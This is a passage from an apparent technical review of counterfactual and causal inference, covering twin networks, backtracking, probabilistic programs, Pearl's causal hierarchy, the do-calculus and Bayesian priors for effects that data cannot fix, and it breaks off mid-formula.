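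The structural model also handles a case that the twin model with fresh noise gets wrong. Suppose we ask how long the headache would have lasted if the friend had taken 250 mg, which is what she did take. The answer has to be 100 minutes. The structural model gives 100 because it uses the same noise for the same tablet. The twin model with fresh noise gives a median of 97 minutes and a range from 85 to 111. We can fix the twin model by drawing new noise only when the dose changes, but that amounts to giving each dose its own noise term.

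This reply seems right about what structural models can express. With enough noise terms, they can reproduce any twin model in which the outcome stays the same whenever the dose does. The remaining objection is that a full structural model takes more work, since it has to specify how the noise behaves at every dose, while the friend's question involves only two. With either notation, we still have to use knowledge of headaches and tablets to decide whether ε_Y belongs to the person or to the tablet.

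### Counterfactuals that change the past

All these calculations assume that someone intervenes to change the dose. In conversation, though, a listener may take "if you had taken 500 mg" to imply that the friend's headache was worse, because otherwise she would not have taken so much. Philosophers call this backtracking, because the reasoning runs from the supposed event back to its causes. It keeps the mechanisms the same and changes the earlier conditions.

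Backtracking can reverse the answer. In the aspirin model, people who choose 500 mg have headaches that last 128 minutes on average, longer than the friend's 100. The prediction for her would also be 128 minutes if nothing about her actual headache carried over into the hypothetical world.

The standard recipe always intervenes, so it cannot express this reading. A joint distribution can, provided that the noise can differ between the worlds. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2023) define backtracking counterfactuals by a joint distribution over the observed and counterfactual settings. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite this work as an example of when it is natural to answer a causal question by falling back on plain probability.

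Psychologists had already tried a model of this kind. Lucas and Kemp (2012), in *A unified theory of counterfactual reasoning*, give each noise term U a hypothetical counterpart U′. With probability s, U′ takes the value that U actually had. Otherwise it takes a new value from the original distribution:

P(U′ | U) = s δ(U′ = U) + (1 − s) P(U′)

Here δ puts all its probability on the actual value. Setting s to 1 gives Balke and Pearl's twin network, and setting it to 0 discards everything we know about the actual case. For the severely ill patient, the answer rises from 0.17 to 0.5 as s falls from 1 to 0.

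The model also distinguishes supposing that someone changed a variable from supposing that it simply had a different value. In a chain of three transponders, A activates B and B activates C. A is on half the time, each link works with probability 0.8, and nothing else can activate B or C. All three are on, and we want the probability that A would still have been on if B had been off. If somebody had disabled B, we cut the arrow into it, and the probability is 0.89 with s = 0.77, the value that Lucas and Kemp use. If B had been off without interference, we leave the arrow in place and condition on B′ = 0. The probability then falls to 0.26, because the most likely explanation for B being off is that A was off too.

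People make a similar distinction. In a 2005 experiment by Sloman and Lagnado, participants learned that A and C had happened, then imagined that B had not. They mostly thought A would still have happened when somebody had prevented B, but were less sure when B was merely observed not to happen. For C, which comes after B, the wording made little difference.

Lucas and Kemp also use experiments that Rips published in 2010. In one, a machine component had two causes, one operating 5 per cent of the time and the other 95 per cent. With everything running, participants had to say whether each cause would be operating if the component were not. When the component needed both causes, they tended to say that the 95 per cent cause would still be operating. When either cause alone was sure to start the component, most said that neither would be. A model that treats every supposition as an intervention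 predicts that people will say both causes would still be operating in every case.

These experiments test how people understand a question, so they can't settle which answer is correct. The value of 0.77 is also the one that best fits Rips's data, so the model's success with those data is partly due to tuning. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that "if" has both readings in ordinary use, so anyone who asks a counterfactual question about a past decision needs to say which one they intend.

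### Counterfactuals in probabilistic programs

The aspirin model has exact formulas, but most models do not. A more general approach is to write the model as a probabilistic program, a program whose random choices define a probability distribution over its runs. Two worlds share a noise variable if the program samples it once and uses the value in both.

Perov, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *MultiVerse*, built a system of this kind at the health technology company Babylon Health. It uses importance sampling, which approximates a posterior with a collection of weighted guesses:

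1. Draw many samples of the unknown quantities, and weight each by how well it accounts for the evidence.
2. In every sample, set the variable in question to its hypothetical value.
3. Recompute whatever depends on that variable, and take the weighted average of the outcome.

For the severely ill patient, the first step draws many values of N and gives zero weight to those below 0.4. The second step sets treatment to 1, and the patient then recovers in samples that make up about a sixth of the remaining weight.

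Drawing values blindly doesn't work for the friend's headache, because a random draw will almost never produce a duration of exactly 100 minutes. MultiVerse therefore includes random procedures that can run backwards. Given a sampled severity, the program solves the equation for the value of ε_Y that yields 100 minutes, and weights the sample by how probable that value is. Every sample gives 50 minutes for the larger dose if the program keeps this ε_Y in the third step, but the samples spread out around 49 if it draws a new one.

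Perov and colleagues tested MultiVerse on 1,000 randomly generated structural causal models with yes-or-no variables, small enough to calculate the exact answers. It produced 5,000 samples 14 times as fast as version 0.4.1 of Pyro, a general-purpose library. The average error was 0.0054 for an optimised version of MultiVerse and 0.0072 for Pyro. Part of the gain arose because they used Pyro in a way that required sampling twice. They note that Pyro users could avoid this by reusing the stored runs, which would make the method much like their own.

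OmegaC is a programming language that Tavares and others designed for counterfactual inference. Its intervention operator, which is similar to "do", takes a random quantity in a program and returns a second version of it, computed from the same random draws but with some other part of the program replaced. A programmer can then condition on the original quantity and ask about the altered one. OmegaC's designers write that counterfactuals "cannot be expressed through probabilistic conditioning alone", which Mlodozeniec and colleagues quote as an example of the view they oppose. The remark is true of a program that describes only the actual world, but once the operator has added the second version, the rest of the calculation is conditioning.

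### Two worlds or one in ProbLog

Logic programs consist of facts and if-then rules. In the language ProbLog, some of the facts can hold with only a stated probability. Kiesel and colleagues extended ProbLog to counterfactual queries and illustrated the method with a sprinkler beside a road. It is spring or summer with probability 0.5. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.7 in those seasons and is always off in autumn and winter. The probability of rain is 0.1 in spring or summer and 0.6 in autumn or winter. Rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet, and a wet road is slippery.

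Suppose we see that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery, and we ask whether the road would be slippery if the sprinkler were off. The procedure writes every rule twice, once for the evidence and once for the hypothesis, with both sets using the same random facts. In the hypothetical set, it deletes the rule that turns the sprinkler on. ProbLog then computes an ordinary conditional probability, which is 0.1. Without any evidence, the probability of a slippery road with the sprinkler off would be 0.35. The evidence lowers it because we can infer from the running sprinkler that it is spring or summer, when rain is rare.

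Kiesel and colleagues prove that the doubled program gives the same answers as the three-step recipe if the rules have exactly one solution for every setting of the random facts and every intervention. Programs without circular rules meet this condition.

In *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, Habib, Belle and He (2026) try to avoid the twin network's second copy. They adapt a kind of graph that Richardson and Robins introduced, which splits the variable under intervention into its natural value and its imposed value. Their algorithm deletes the rules for that variable, puts the imposed value wherever other rules mention it, and then conditions on the evidence in this one altered program. On randomly generated graphs, with up to five pieces of evidence and five interventions, the algorithm took on average about 65 per cent as long as the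 twin network.

However, the algorithm as printed gives wrong answers when the intervention could have changed the evidence. Suppose we see only a slippery road and ask whether it would be slippery with the sprinkler off. The road is slippery with probability 0.665 and rain has probability 0.35, so the twin network gives 0.35 / 0.665, or about 0.53. The single-world algorithm first removes the sprinkler and then conditions on the road being slippery, so it returns 1. The proof of correctness avoids this error because it evaluates the evidence in an unaltered copy of the rules, which the printed algorithm does not keep. The reported experiments compare program size and running time but not the answers. The saving is therefore credible only for questions whose evidence the intervention cannot affect, such as evidence about the season.

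Habib and colleagues also object that twin networks rely on independence assumptions about two worlds at once, which no experiment can test. This criticism is fair, but it applies to counterfactual questions as much as to twin networks, because anyone who asks whether a road that was slippery would have been dry is comparing two worlds, however many copies of the rules the program contains.

### Models compiled for speed

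Exact inference is often slow, so researchers have developed models in which computing a conditional probability takes time proportional to the size of the model. One type is the sum-product network, a layered arrangement of weighted sums and products learned from data. If counterfactuals are conditional probabilities, such models might seem to make causal questions quick to answer too.

Papantonis and Belle (2020), in *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models*, found that they mostly do not. They took a published method for converting a sum-product network into a Bayesian network and applied interventions to the result. The conversion attributes every dependence between recorded variables to hidden ones, so all the arrows run from hidden variables to recorded ones. Setting a recorded variable then never affects another:

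P(other variables | do(X = x)) = P(other variables)

A sum-product network trained on the illness example could reproduce the recovery rates of 0.58 among treated patients and 0.72 among untreated ones. After the conversion, it would predict a recovery rate of 0.65 whether everyone took the drug or nobody did.

They had slightly more success with probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, which attach probabilities to a logical formula. The parts of the formula can serve as extra variables, and intervening on them has real effects, though only through fixed logical rules. Intervening on the original variables again changes nothing.

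Papantonis and Belle assume that nobody knows the causal graph in advance, and ask what can be learned from the trained model alone. Their result doesn't rule out using these models to calculate the effect of an intervention when the graph is known. Someone who already accepts the original graph for the illness can take P(z) and P(y | t, z) from the sum-product network, put them into the adjustment formula and get the correct recovery rate of 0.70 for universal treatment.

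## The case that causal questions need more than probability

A trained sum-product network can reproduce every recovery rate in the records and still wrongly predict what would happen if every patient got the drug, because those rates do not determine the effect of changing how patients get it. Judea Pearl argues that no probability distribution over recorded variables determines the effect of such a change. Lattimore and Rohde quote his remark that elementary facts such as "mud does not cause rain" "cannot be expressed in the vocabulary of probability calculus".

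He argues that a joint distribution gives only the frequencies that all the mechanisms of a system produce together. An action replaces one mechanism and leaves the others running, so to predict its result we need to know something about the separate mechanisms. If two different sets of mechanisms produce the same frequencies but respond differently to the action, no calculation from the frequencies alone can predict the response. For instance, rain and mud are evidence for each other, but we can't tell from that whether making a field muddy with a hose would cause rain.

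To prove the point, we only need pairs of models that agree on the data and disagree about the question.

### One distribution, two directions

Ortega, in *Measure-Theoretic Causality*, gives an example with the weather W and a barometer B. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, and that the barometer reads low on three quarters of rainy days and one quarter of dry ones. We can factorise the joint distribution in either order:

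P(w, b) = P(w) P(b | w) = P(b) P(w | b)

The product P(w) P(b | w) models the weather as driving the barometer, and P(b) P(w | b) models the barometer as driving the weather. The two products are equal, so records of weather and readings give no evidence for one model over the other. But if somebody forces the needle to a low reading b, the barometer's factor, P(b | w) or P(b), no longer applies. The probability of the weather is then P(w) in the first model and P(w | b) in the second.

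| | Weather drives barometer | Barometer drives weather |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain when we see a low reading | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance of rain when we force a low reading | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Chance of a low reading when we see rain | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance of a low reading when we make it rain | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Ortega puts both worlds into one probability model for a robot that initially considers them equally likely. Observing the weather and the barometer never changes those odds. If the robot forces a low reading and it then rains, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the reversed world from 0.5 to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.6. A Bayesian can therefore learn the direction of causation by ordinary updating, but only from its own actions, and only if its model treats them as interventions.

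Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. The two barometer graphs are equivalent because neither implies any independence. The triangular graph of the illness example has six equivalent versions, including the three that gave recovery rates of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.58 under universal treatment.

Sometimes, though, the data narrow down the direction of the causal arrows. If rain makes a road wet and wetness makes it slippery, then rain and slipperiness are independent once we know whether the road is wet. The same holds if we reverse both arrows, or if both arrows start from wetness. But if rain and a sprinkler each make the road wet, they are independent to begin with and become dependent once we know the road is wet. No other graph with two arrows between these three variables has that pattern.

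Even this inference assumes that independence in the data reflects a missing arrow and not a coincidence. Mossé and colleagues give an example where that assumption fails. Two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, determine two recorded variables, V₁ and V₂. In one model, V₁ copies U₁ and V₂ copies U₂. In a rival model, V₁ is 1 when the coins match. V₂ is 1 when U₁ is 1, and also when V₁ = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. The coins don't match in that last case, so it arises only if somebody sets V₁ to 1.

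In both models, the records show two independent fair coins. If we set V₁ to 1, however, the chance that V₂ is 1 stays at 1/2 in the model with copying and rises to 3/4 in the other. We can't detect this difference from the records alone. Mossé and colleagues add that for every causal model, there is another that agrees with it on all observational probabilities but disagrees on some causal statement.

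### Two games that no experiment can tell apart

Experiments would settle all of these cases, but they leave a second gap. Let X and U be independent fair coins, with U hidden, and compare two models for Y:

Y = U

Y = X xor U

"Xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. We can think of both models as games in which a host tosses a coin and a player guesses the result at random. X is 0 if the player guesses heads and 1 if the player guesses tails. U is 1 if the coin lands heads, and Y is 1 if the player wins. Under Y = X xor U, the player wins by guessing correctly. Under Y = U, the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, regardless of the guess.

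Suppose we record only guesses and wins. In both games, each combination of the two occurs a quarter of the time. If we tell the player what to guess, the chance of winning is 1/2 in both games. If we fix whether the player wins, each guess still has probability 1/2. So every experiment we can do with X and Y gives the same results in both games.

Suppose a player guesses heads and loses, so X = 0 and Y = 0. In both games, the coin must have landed tails (U = 0). Had the player guessed tails, they would certainly have won the guessing game and certainly have lost the lottery. The review article *Causal Inference* (2025) uses such a bet, with a $10,000 prize, to separate the two kinds of question. Guessing tails instead of heads does not change the average winnings, but it would have won this player $10,000.

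It helps to sort rounds of the games by how the outcome would respond to each guess:

| Type of round | Result if the guess is heads | Result if the guess is tails | Share in the lottery | Share in the guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lost | Loss | Loss | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always won | Win | Win | 1/2 | 0 |
| Won only with tails | Loss | Win | 0 | 1/2 |
| Won only with heads | Win | Loss | 0 | 1/2 |

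An experiment measures how often players win with each guess. It can't show whether a round won with one guess would have been lost with the other, because each round allows only one guess.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who defend the probabilistic side, construct a similar pair of models from their aspirin model. They replace the noise term ε_Y with its inverse, 1/ε_Y, whenever the dose is below one unit. This doesn't change the distribution of the data, because ε_Y and 1/ε_Y have the same distribution. Suppose someone's headache on such a small dose lasted 10 per cent longer than its severity and the dose would predict. If the noise term keeps the same value at a dose above one unit, the original model predicts that the headache would again last 10 per cent longer than expected, while the altered model predicts that it would be 9 per cent shorter.

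One could respond that a question no experiment can settle has no real content. Bareinboim and his co-authors mention Dawid as a sceptic about counterfactuals. The coin bet is a good reply to general scepticism, since anyone who saw the coin land tails knows what a guess of tails would have won. We can also tell the games apart with an ordinary experiment if we record U, because when the coin lands tails, players told to guess tails always win one game and always lose the other. The gap therefore depends on which variables we can record. With headaches, nobody knows how to record everything that ε_Y stands for, so the sceptic's position is harder to dismiss.

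### The causal hierarchy theorem

Both gaps are cases where knowledge at one rung of Pearl's ladder of causation is not enough to answer questions at the next. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that this is usually so. They call the rungs layers and illustrate them with an imaginary drug.

A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most resistant patients, and nobody else, develop high blood pressure, which doctors usually treat with a drug. All resistant patients survive if they take the drug, and 70 per cent survive if they don't. Patients without resistance all die if they take the drug, and 30 per cent survive if they don't.

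| Layer | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many treated and untreated patients survive? | 74% and 32% |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took the drug, or if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Imagining | How many of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug? | 2% |

A fully specified structural causal model can answer questions at all three layers. A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if all models that agree on every probability at the lower layer also agree on everything at the higher layer. The causal hierarchy theorem states that this almost never happens, so someone who knows only the probabilities at a lower layer usually can't answer every question at a higher one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" expresses a similar idea, that causal conclusions require causal assumptions.

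"Almost never" here means that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. They take up none of the volume of the space of models, just as a line takes up none of the volume of a room. Each point in that space stands for all the models that assign the same probability to every counterfactual, and its coordinates are probabilities. The theorem covers models that have no causal cycles and finitely many recorded variables, each with finitely many values.

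If the guess stays random and the shares of the four types of round vary, every possible game is a point in a tetrahedron with one type at each corner, because the shares add up to 1. The lottery is at the midpoint of one edge, and the guessing game is at the midpoint of the opposite edge. All the games on the straight line between them give the same experimental results, but the answer to the losing player's question ranges from 0 to 1 along that line. Experiments determine the shares only if one of the guesses always wins or always loses. Those games lie on the tetrahedron's other four edges, which take up none of its volume.

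A set of models can have zero volume and still be common or important in practice. Models in which treatment is unrelated to everything else that affects recovery also have zero volume, and people create such systems whenever they run a randomised trial. The choice of measure is also questionable, since real mechanisms are not drawn at random from a space of models. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, therefore prove a version of the result in which the exceptions are small in a topological sense rather than in volume.

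The word "almost" isn't needed for the step from seeing to doing. Mossé and colleagues state that, without assumptions, the effect of an intervention can never be inferred from observational data. Exceptions like the four edges arise in the step from experiments to counterfactuals.

The theorem also implies less about individual questions than it may seem to, because a layer fails to collapse if even one of its probabilities is left open, and data can still narrow that probability down. In the drug example, a trial would show that 25 per cent of patients survive if everyone takes the drug. According to the records, 21.5 per cent of all patients take it and survive. The other 3.5 per cent must be untreated patients who would survive if they took the drug. Even if all of them were among the 48.3 per cent who went untreated and died, the drug would have saved only about 7 per cent of that group.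 The trial and the records together can't establish the figure of 2 per cent, but they put it between 0 and about 7 per cent.

### Pearl and Gelman

In January 2019, Andrew Gelman wrote a blog review of *The Book of Why*, a popular book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. Mlodozeniec and colleagues quote from the exchange that followed. Gelman found it "baffling that Pearl and his colleagues keep taking statistical problems" and complicating them with causal structure. Pearl replied in the comments that "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator", and added that solving one toy problem would teach more than ten debates.

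Gelman also accepts what the two-model examples prove, that data analysis alone can't solve causal problems and substantive assumptions are necessary, but he prefers to express those assumptions differently. In *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), he says he finds it easier to think about selection bias in terms of multilevel models, which treat the parameters of different settings as related but not identical.

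In the aspirin example, such a model could give the drug one strength, c, when people choose their own dose and another, c\*, when somebody assigns the dose. Both would come from a common distribution with spread τ. Setting τ to zero makes the two strengths equal, as in the twin model, while a larger τ expresses doubt about whether the drug works equally well in both settings. A survey of people who chose their own dose contains no information about the difference between c\* and c, so the size of τ has to come from other studies that cover both settings, or from judgement.

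### What "statistical" covers

Mlodozeniec and colleagues think the dispute is mainly about terminology. Pearl describes statistical analysis as the study of a distribution under static conditions, and causal analysis as the study of how events respond when conditions change. They object that statisticians have long studied changing conditions too, for example when a model trained on one population is used to make predictions about another. They add that causal questions aren't unusual in needing assumptions, because every inference needs them.

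Whether this answers Pearl depends on which of his claims we consider. He claims that the vocabulary of probability cannot express causal facts, and here the reply succeeds. Let M\* and R\* be mud and rain in a setting where somebody decides at random whether to make mud. "Mud does not cause rain" then implies

P(R\* = 1 | M\* = 1) = P(R\* = 1 | M\* = 0)

which is an ordinary statement of probability. We do have to explain in words that somebody is making the mud, but the do-operator needs the same explanation. What we can't do is write the statement using only the distribution of mud and rain as they normally occur.

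Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept Pearl's claim that nothing in a distribution determines how it would change under new conditions. Their twin model fills this gap with equations that the modeller has to supply, such as q(y | t, z) = p(y | t, z).

Pearl's supporters can also say that these assumptions differ in kind from most others in statistics. A larger survey can refute the assumption that log duration falls linearly with log dose among people with equally bad headaches, but no survey of people who choose their own dose can refute the assumption that an assigned dose works like a chosen one. This difference seems real, and calling both "subjective assumptions" hides it. However, it doesn't separate causal inference from statistics in practice. A hospital that uses another hospital's diagnostic model also assumes that some relationship carries over, and it can't check this with the other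 hospital's data alone.

In a later paper, Pearl instead calls a concept "associational" if we can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables, and "causal" if we can't. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider this clearer than his earlier distinction but complain that it makes a great many concepts causal. By this definition, the hospital's assumption is causal even if nobody there is planning an intervention.

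Pearl's side makes a stronger claim about counterfactuals. A teaching note from his department, *3 layer causal hierarchy*, says that we can compute them only with structural equation models "or properties of such models". The two games show that this is partly right. To answer the losing player's question, a model has to specify how often a round lost under one guess would have been won under the other, which experiments leave open. Structural equations provide this information, but so does a table with the shares of the four types of round, which is an ordinary joint distribution.

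### Computing with causal assumptions

The hierarchy theorem limits what follows from data without assumptions. How hard it is to work out the consequences of given assumptions is a separate question. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the two are independent, because no amount of computing time will give answers about a higher layer if a language can express only the questions of a lower one.

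Mossé and colleagues measure the difficulty of probabilistic and causal reasoning by how hard it is to decide whether any model satisfies a given list of statements about probabilities. If the statements only compare probabilities or sums of probabilities, the problem is complete for NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If they contain conditional probabilities or products, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. In both cases, allowing statements about interventions and counterfactuals doesn't change the problem's complexity class.

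Their proof turns causal statements into plain ones, in much the same way as the table of rounds does:

1. For every intervention that the statements mention, write down the value that each variable would take. One complete set of such values is a "state description".
2. Guess a causal order for the variables and a short list of state descriptions. If the statements can all be true together, then a list no longer than the statements themselves is enough.
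3. Check that no description makes a variable depend on one that comes later in the order.
4. Replace each causal probability with the total probability of the descriptions in which it comes true.

In the games, the last step gives

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(always won) + P(won only with tails)

The right-hand side contains no "do", but it still has causal content because the four types are defined by what would happen under each of the two guesses.

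The result depends on how we write the statements. Mossé and colleagues' languages have no Σ sign, so we have to write out every term of a sum. An adjustment formula with 30 yes-or-no confounders then has more than a billion terms. Complexity theory measures effort relative to the length of the problem, so the same calculation looks easier with every term written out than with a single Σ.

Dörfler, van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz later studied languages with such sums. They report that if formulas can add probabilities but not multiply them, the problem is in an apparently harder class at each step from observation to intervention to counterfactuals. If formulas can also multiply, the problem is in the same very hard class for all three, the one van der Zander and colleagues identified earlier.

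These results are compatible with the earlier ones because they concern different languages. A short formula with a Σ can refer to a separate intervention for each combination of values of 30 variables. A state description would then have to list the outcomes of more than a billion interventions, so the translation would no longer be efficient. A purely probabilistic formula of the same length still refers to only one setting. The claim that causal reasoning is no harder than probabilistic reasoning therefore holds for statements written out in full, but not for every language that uses the compact sums common in statistics.

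## What Bayesian inference does when data cannot fix a causal effect

The causal hierarchy theorem is about data without causal assumptions. In practice, researchers usually assume a causal graph and then need to know whether the graph and the data together determine the effect they care about. They can use Pearl's do-calculus to find out. Bayesian inference produces a posterior for the effect whether or not they do, so researchers have to work out separately how much of that posterior came from the data.

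### The do-calculus

The do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains a "do". If we can remove every "do" by applying them repeatedly, we are left with a formula that we can compute from the observational distribution. Lattimore and Rohde give a simplified version for an intervention on a single variable T:

- Rule 1 drops an observation: P(y | do(t), z, w) = P(y | do(t), z) if Y is independent of W given Z and T, in the graph without the arrows into T.
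- Rule 2 turns an action into an observation: P(y | do(t), z) = P(y | t, z) if Y is independent of T given Z, in the graph without the arrows out of T.
- Rule 3 drops an action: P(y | do(t), z) = P(y | z) if Y is independent of T given Z, in the graph without the arrows into T, and Z is not a descendant of T.

Rule 2 works because deleting the arrows out of T removes all of T's effects, so any remaining dependence between T and Y must have another source, such as a common cause. If none remains, Y has the same distribution whether we observe T = t or set T to t.

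In the illness example, we first split the effect by severity:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P(z | do(t))

Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(y | t, z), because severity is the only other link between treatment and recovery. Rule 3 turns the second into P(z), because treatment does not affect severity. The result is the earlier adjustment formula, also called the back-door formula because adjusting for severity blocks the paths that leave the treatment through an arrow pointing into it.

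The formula given earlier for smoking (X), tar (Z) and cancer (Y), where nobody recorded the confounder, is called the front-door formula. Its derivation has three parts:

1. Nothing confounds smoking and tar, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x).
2. The hidden factor is linked to tar only through smoking, which we have recorded. The back-door formula therefore gives the effect of tar: P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).
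3. Smoking acts only through tar, so we can chain the two effects: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

In 2006, two pairs of researchers proved that the rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of steps removes the "do", the effect is not identifiable from the graph and the observational distribution. There is also an algorithm that either finds a formula or reports that none exists. These results make no assumptions about the shape of the equations, so an unidentifiable effect can become identifiable if the researcher assumes, for instance, that all the relationships are straight lines.

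Even when a causal effect is identifiable, it can be hard to estimate. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) revisits a result that Robins and Ritov published in 1997. Even when researchers have recorded every confounder, there may be no uniformly consistent estimator, meaning one that is accurate in large samples whatever the true distribution is. This is because the outcome can depend on the confounders in arbitrarily complicated ways. A successful randomised trial avoids this problem because the analyst doesn't need to model that dependence.

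### Four problems solved with both methods

Lattimore and Rohde compare the do-calculus with their Bayesian construction on four problems. Two are the versions of Simpson's paradox described earlier, and the other two have hidden confounders.

| Causal graph | do-calculus | Bayesian construction |
|---|---|---|
| Z influences treatment and outcome | 0.438 and 0.636 | 0.439 and 0.630 |
| Treatment influences Z, and both influence the outcome | 0.556 and 0.540 | 0.555 and 0.539 |
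| A hidden factor influences treatment and outcome | No formula | Depends on the prior, however much data there is |
| The same, but treatment acts only through a recorded variable | Front-door formula | Converges to the front-door formula |

The figures are the chances of a good outcome under treatments 0 and 1. Lattimore and Rohde analyze the problems with hidden confounders algebraically, without a numerical example.

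When a hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome, the model has more unknowns than the data can determine. *A Semiparametric Approach to Model-based Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Studies* (2019) counts seven unknown parameters in the simplest case, where treatment, outcome and hidden factor are all yes-or-no variables, but the data supply three independent numbers.

Lattimore and Rohde write Ω for the quantities that the data can determine and Ψ for those that determine the effect of the intervention. The prediction is then

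P(y\* | t\*, data) = ∫∫ P(y\* | t\*, Ψ) P(Ψ | Ω) P(Ω | data) dΩ dΨ

Data sharpen the last factor, P(Ω | data), but they never change P(Ψ | Ω), which comes entirely from the prior. Lattimore and Rohde therefore suggest using a default prior for Ω and thinking very carefully about P(Ψ | Ω), though they expect many people to find this too difficult.

The front-door problem is harder for Bayesians than it looks in the table. In principle, they could put priors on everything, including the hidden factor, and the posterior for the effect would converge to the right value. But the hidden factor may have any number of states, and the posterior for its parameters would be high-dimensional and would never converge. Lattimore and Rohde say that this direct approach would need sophisticated approximations, and they don't attempt it. Instead, they sum out the hidden factor by hand and rewrite the model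 in terms of parameters that the data can determine, which gives an expression they call "distinctly Pearlian".

They admit that it is unclear how to find such rewritings systematically and tractably, and they speculate that the do-calculus algorithm could be adapted to find them. This limits their title's claim that Bayes' rule can replace the do-calculus. Their Bayesian solution reaches the same answer, but researchers had already used the do-calculus to discover that the answer existed.

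### An effect between 0.3 and 0.8

The problem with a hidden confounder is easiest to see with a single unknown number. Suppose that half of all patients take a treatment (X = 1) and that 60 per cent of them recover (Y = 1). An unrecorded factor may influence both who takes the treatment and who recovers. If everyone took it, the chance of recovery would be

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × q = 0.3 + 0.5q

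Here q is the chance that a patient who did not take the treatment would have recovered with it. We never observe this. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 0.3 and 0.8.

A Bayesian gives q a prior. The probability of the records depends on how many patients take the treatment and on the recovery rates with and without it, but not on q. If the prior for q is independent of the prior for those quantities, Bayes' rule multiplies it by a constant, so

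p(q | data) = p(q)

Suppose two researchers have unlimited records. One uses a flat prior, in which all values of q are equally likely. The other thinks that patients who go without the treatment are mostly too ill to benefit from it, and so uses a pessimistic prior with mean 0.2 and density proportional to q(1 − q)⁷.

| | Flat prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of recovery if everyone is treated | 0.55 | 0.40 |
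| 95 per cent interval | 0.31 to 0.79 | 0.31 to 0.54 |
| Probability that more than half would recover | 0.60 | 0.07 |

More records of the same kind won't bring them closer together. With flat priors throughout, the posterior for the effect has a standard deviation of 0.149 with 100 patients and still 0.144 with unlimited patients. The standard deviation for the recovery rate among treated patients is 0.07 with 100 patients and falls towards zero as records accumulate. *Bayesian Inference for Sequential Treatments under Latent Sequential Ignorability* (2016) describes the general pattern. With unlimited data, the posterior for an identifiable quantity shrinks to a single value, while the posterior for a partially identified one shrinks only to the set of values that the data allow.

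A different kind of record can settle the matter. Suppose that the treatment acts only by lowering blood pressure, that the hidden factor has no direct influence on blood pressure, and that somebody has measured it. It fell in 80 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated ones, with these recovery rates:

| | Blood pressure fell | Blood pressure did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 65% | 40% |
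| Untreated | 35% | 10% |

The overall recovery rate among treated patients is still 60 per cent. Lowering everyone's blood pressure would, by the front-door formula, give a recovery rate of 50 per cent, the average of 65 and 35. If nobody's blood pressure fell, the rate would be 25 per cent. Treating everyone therefore gives a recovery rate of 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, so q is 0.3. Both researchers consider that value of q possible, so with enough of these records both would arrive at a recovery rate of 0.45.

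### Whether the prior reveals the assumption or hides it

Without such records, Bayesians can say that their prior at least makes the assumption explicit. Anyone who reports a single figure for the effect has to choose a value of q. An analyst who assumes no confounding has in effect set q to 0.6, the recovery rate among treated patients, which is a much stronger assumption than either prior in the example. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) makes this point about missing survey answers, a problem with the same structure. A more concentrated prior on the missing answers is a stronger assumption, and the prior may come from an earlier study.

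*Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (2010) uses a model with eight parameters for four observed counts, because nobody recorded the variable of interest. One prior assigns 95 per cent probability to the unrecorded variable having a 5 to 20 per cent chance of being 1 when both recorded variables are 0. The paper also shows that this prior is as strong as data from about 25 yes-or-no trials, so readers can judge whether it is too confident.

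Critics reply that you cannot tell from a posterior alone whether the data informed it. Li, Ding and Mealli (2022), in *Bayesian Causal Inference*, object to the statistician Dennis Lindley's view that every parameter is identifiable in a Bayesian analysis because a proper prior always leads to a proper posterior. They argue that this view blurs the distinction between what we have learned from the data and what we could never learn from them. In their example, nobody ever observes the same patient's outcomes both with and without treatment, so the posterior for the correlation between the two outcomes is usually the same as the prior. They prefer Paul Gustafson's account, in which a parameter is only weakly identifiable if its posterior still depends crucially on the prior in large samples.

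Even committed Bayesians see some force in this. Donald Rubin, who did much to develop the theory of causal effects as comparisons of potential outcomes, says in *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (Li and Mealli, 2014) that "being Bayesian is the right way to approach things". But he also says that simpler methods make it easier to see where the information comes from, whereas with Bayesian methods you just see the answer.

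A more serious problem is that a prior can contain a strong assumption that its author never intended. Zheng, D'Amour and Franks (2021), in *Bayesian Inference and Partial Identification in Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, study many treatments given at once, with gene activity and obesity in mice as their application. Their model has m hidden confounders, whose combined influence on the outcome has a strength and a direction. A uniform prior over directions seems neutral. But they prove that, once the other parameters are fixed, the bias from confounding is then

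bias = 2B(V − ½)

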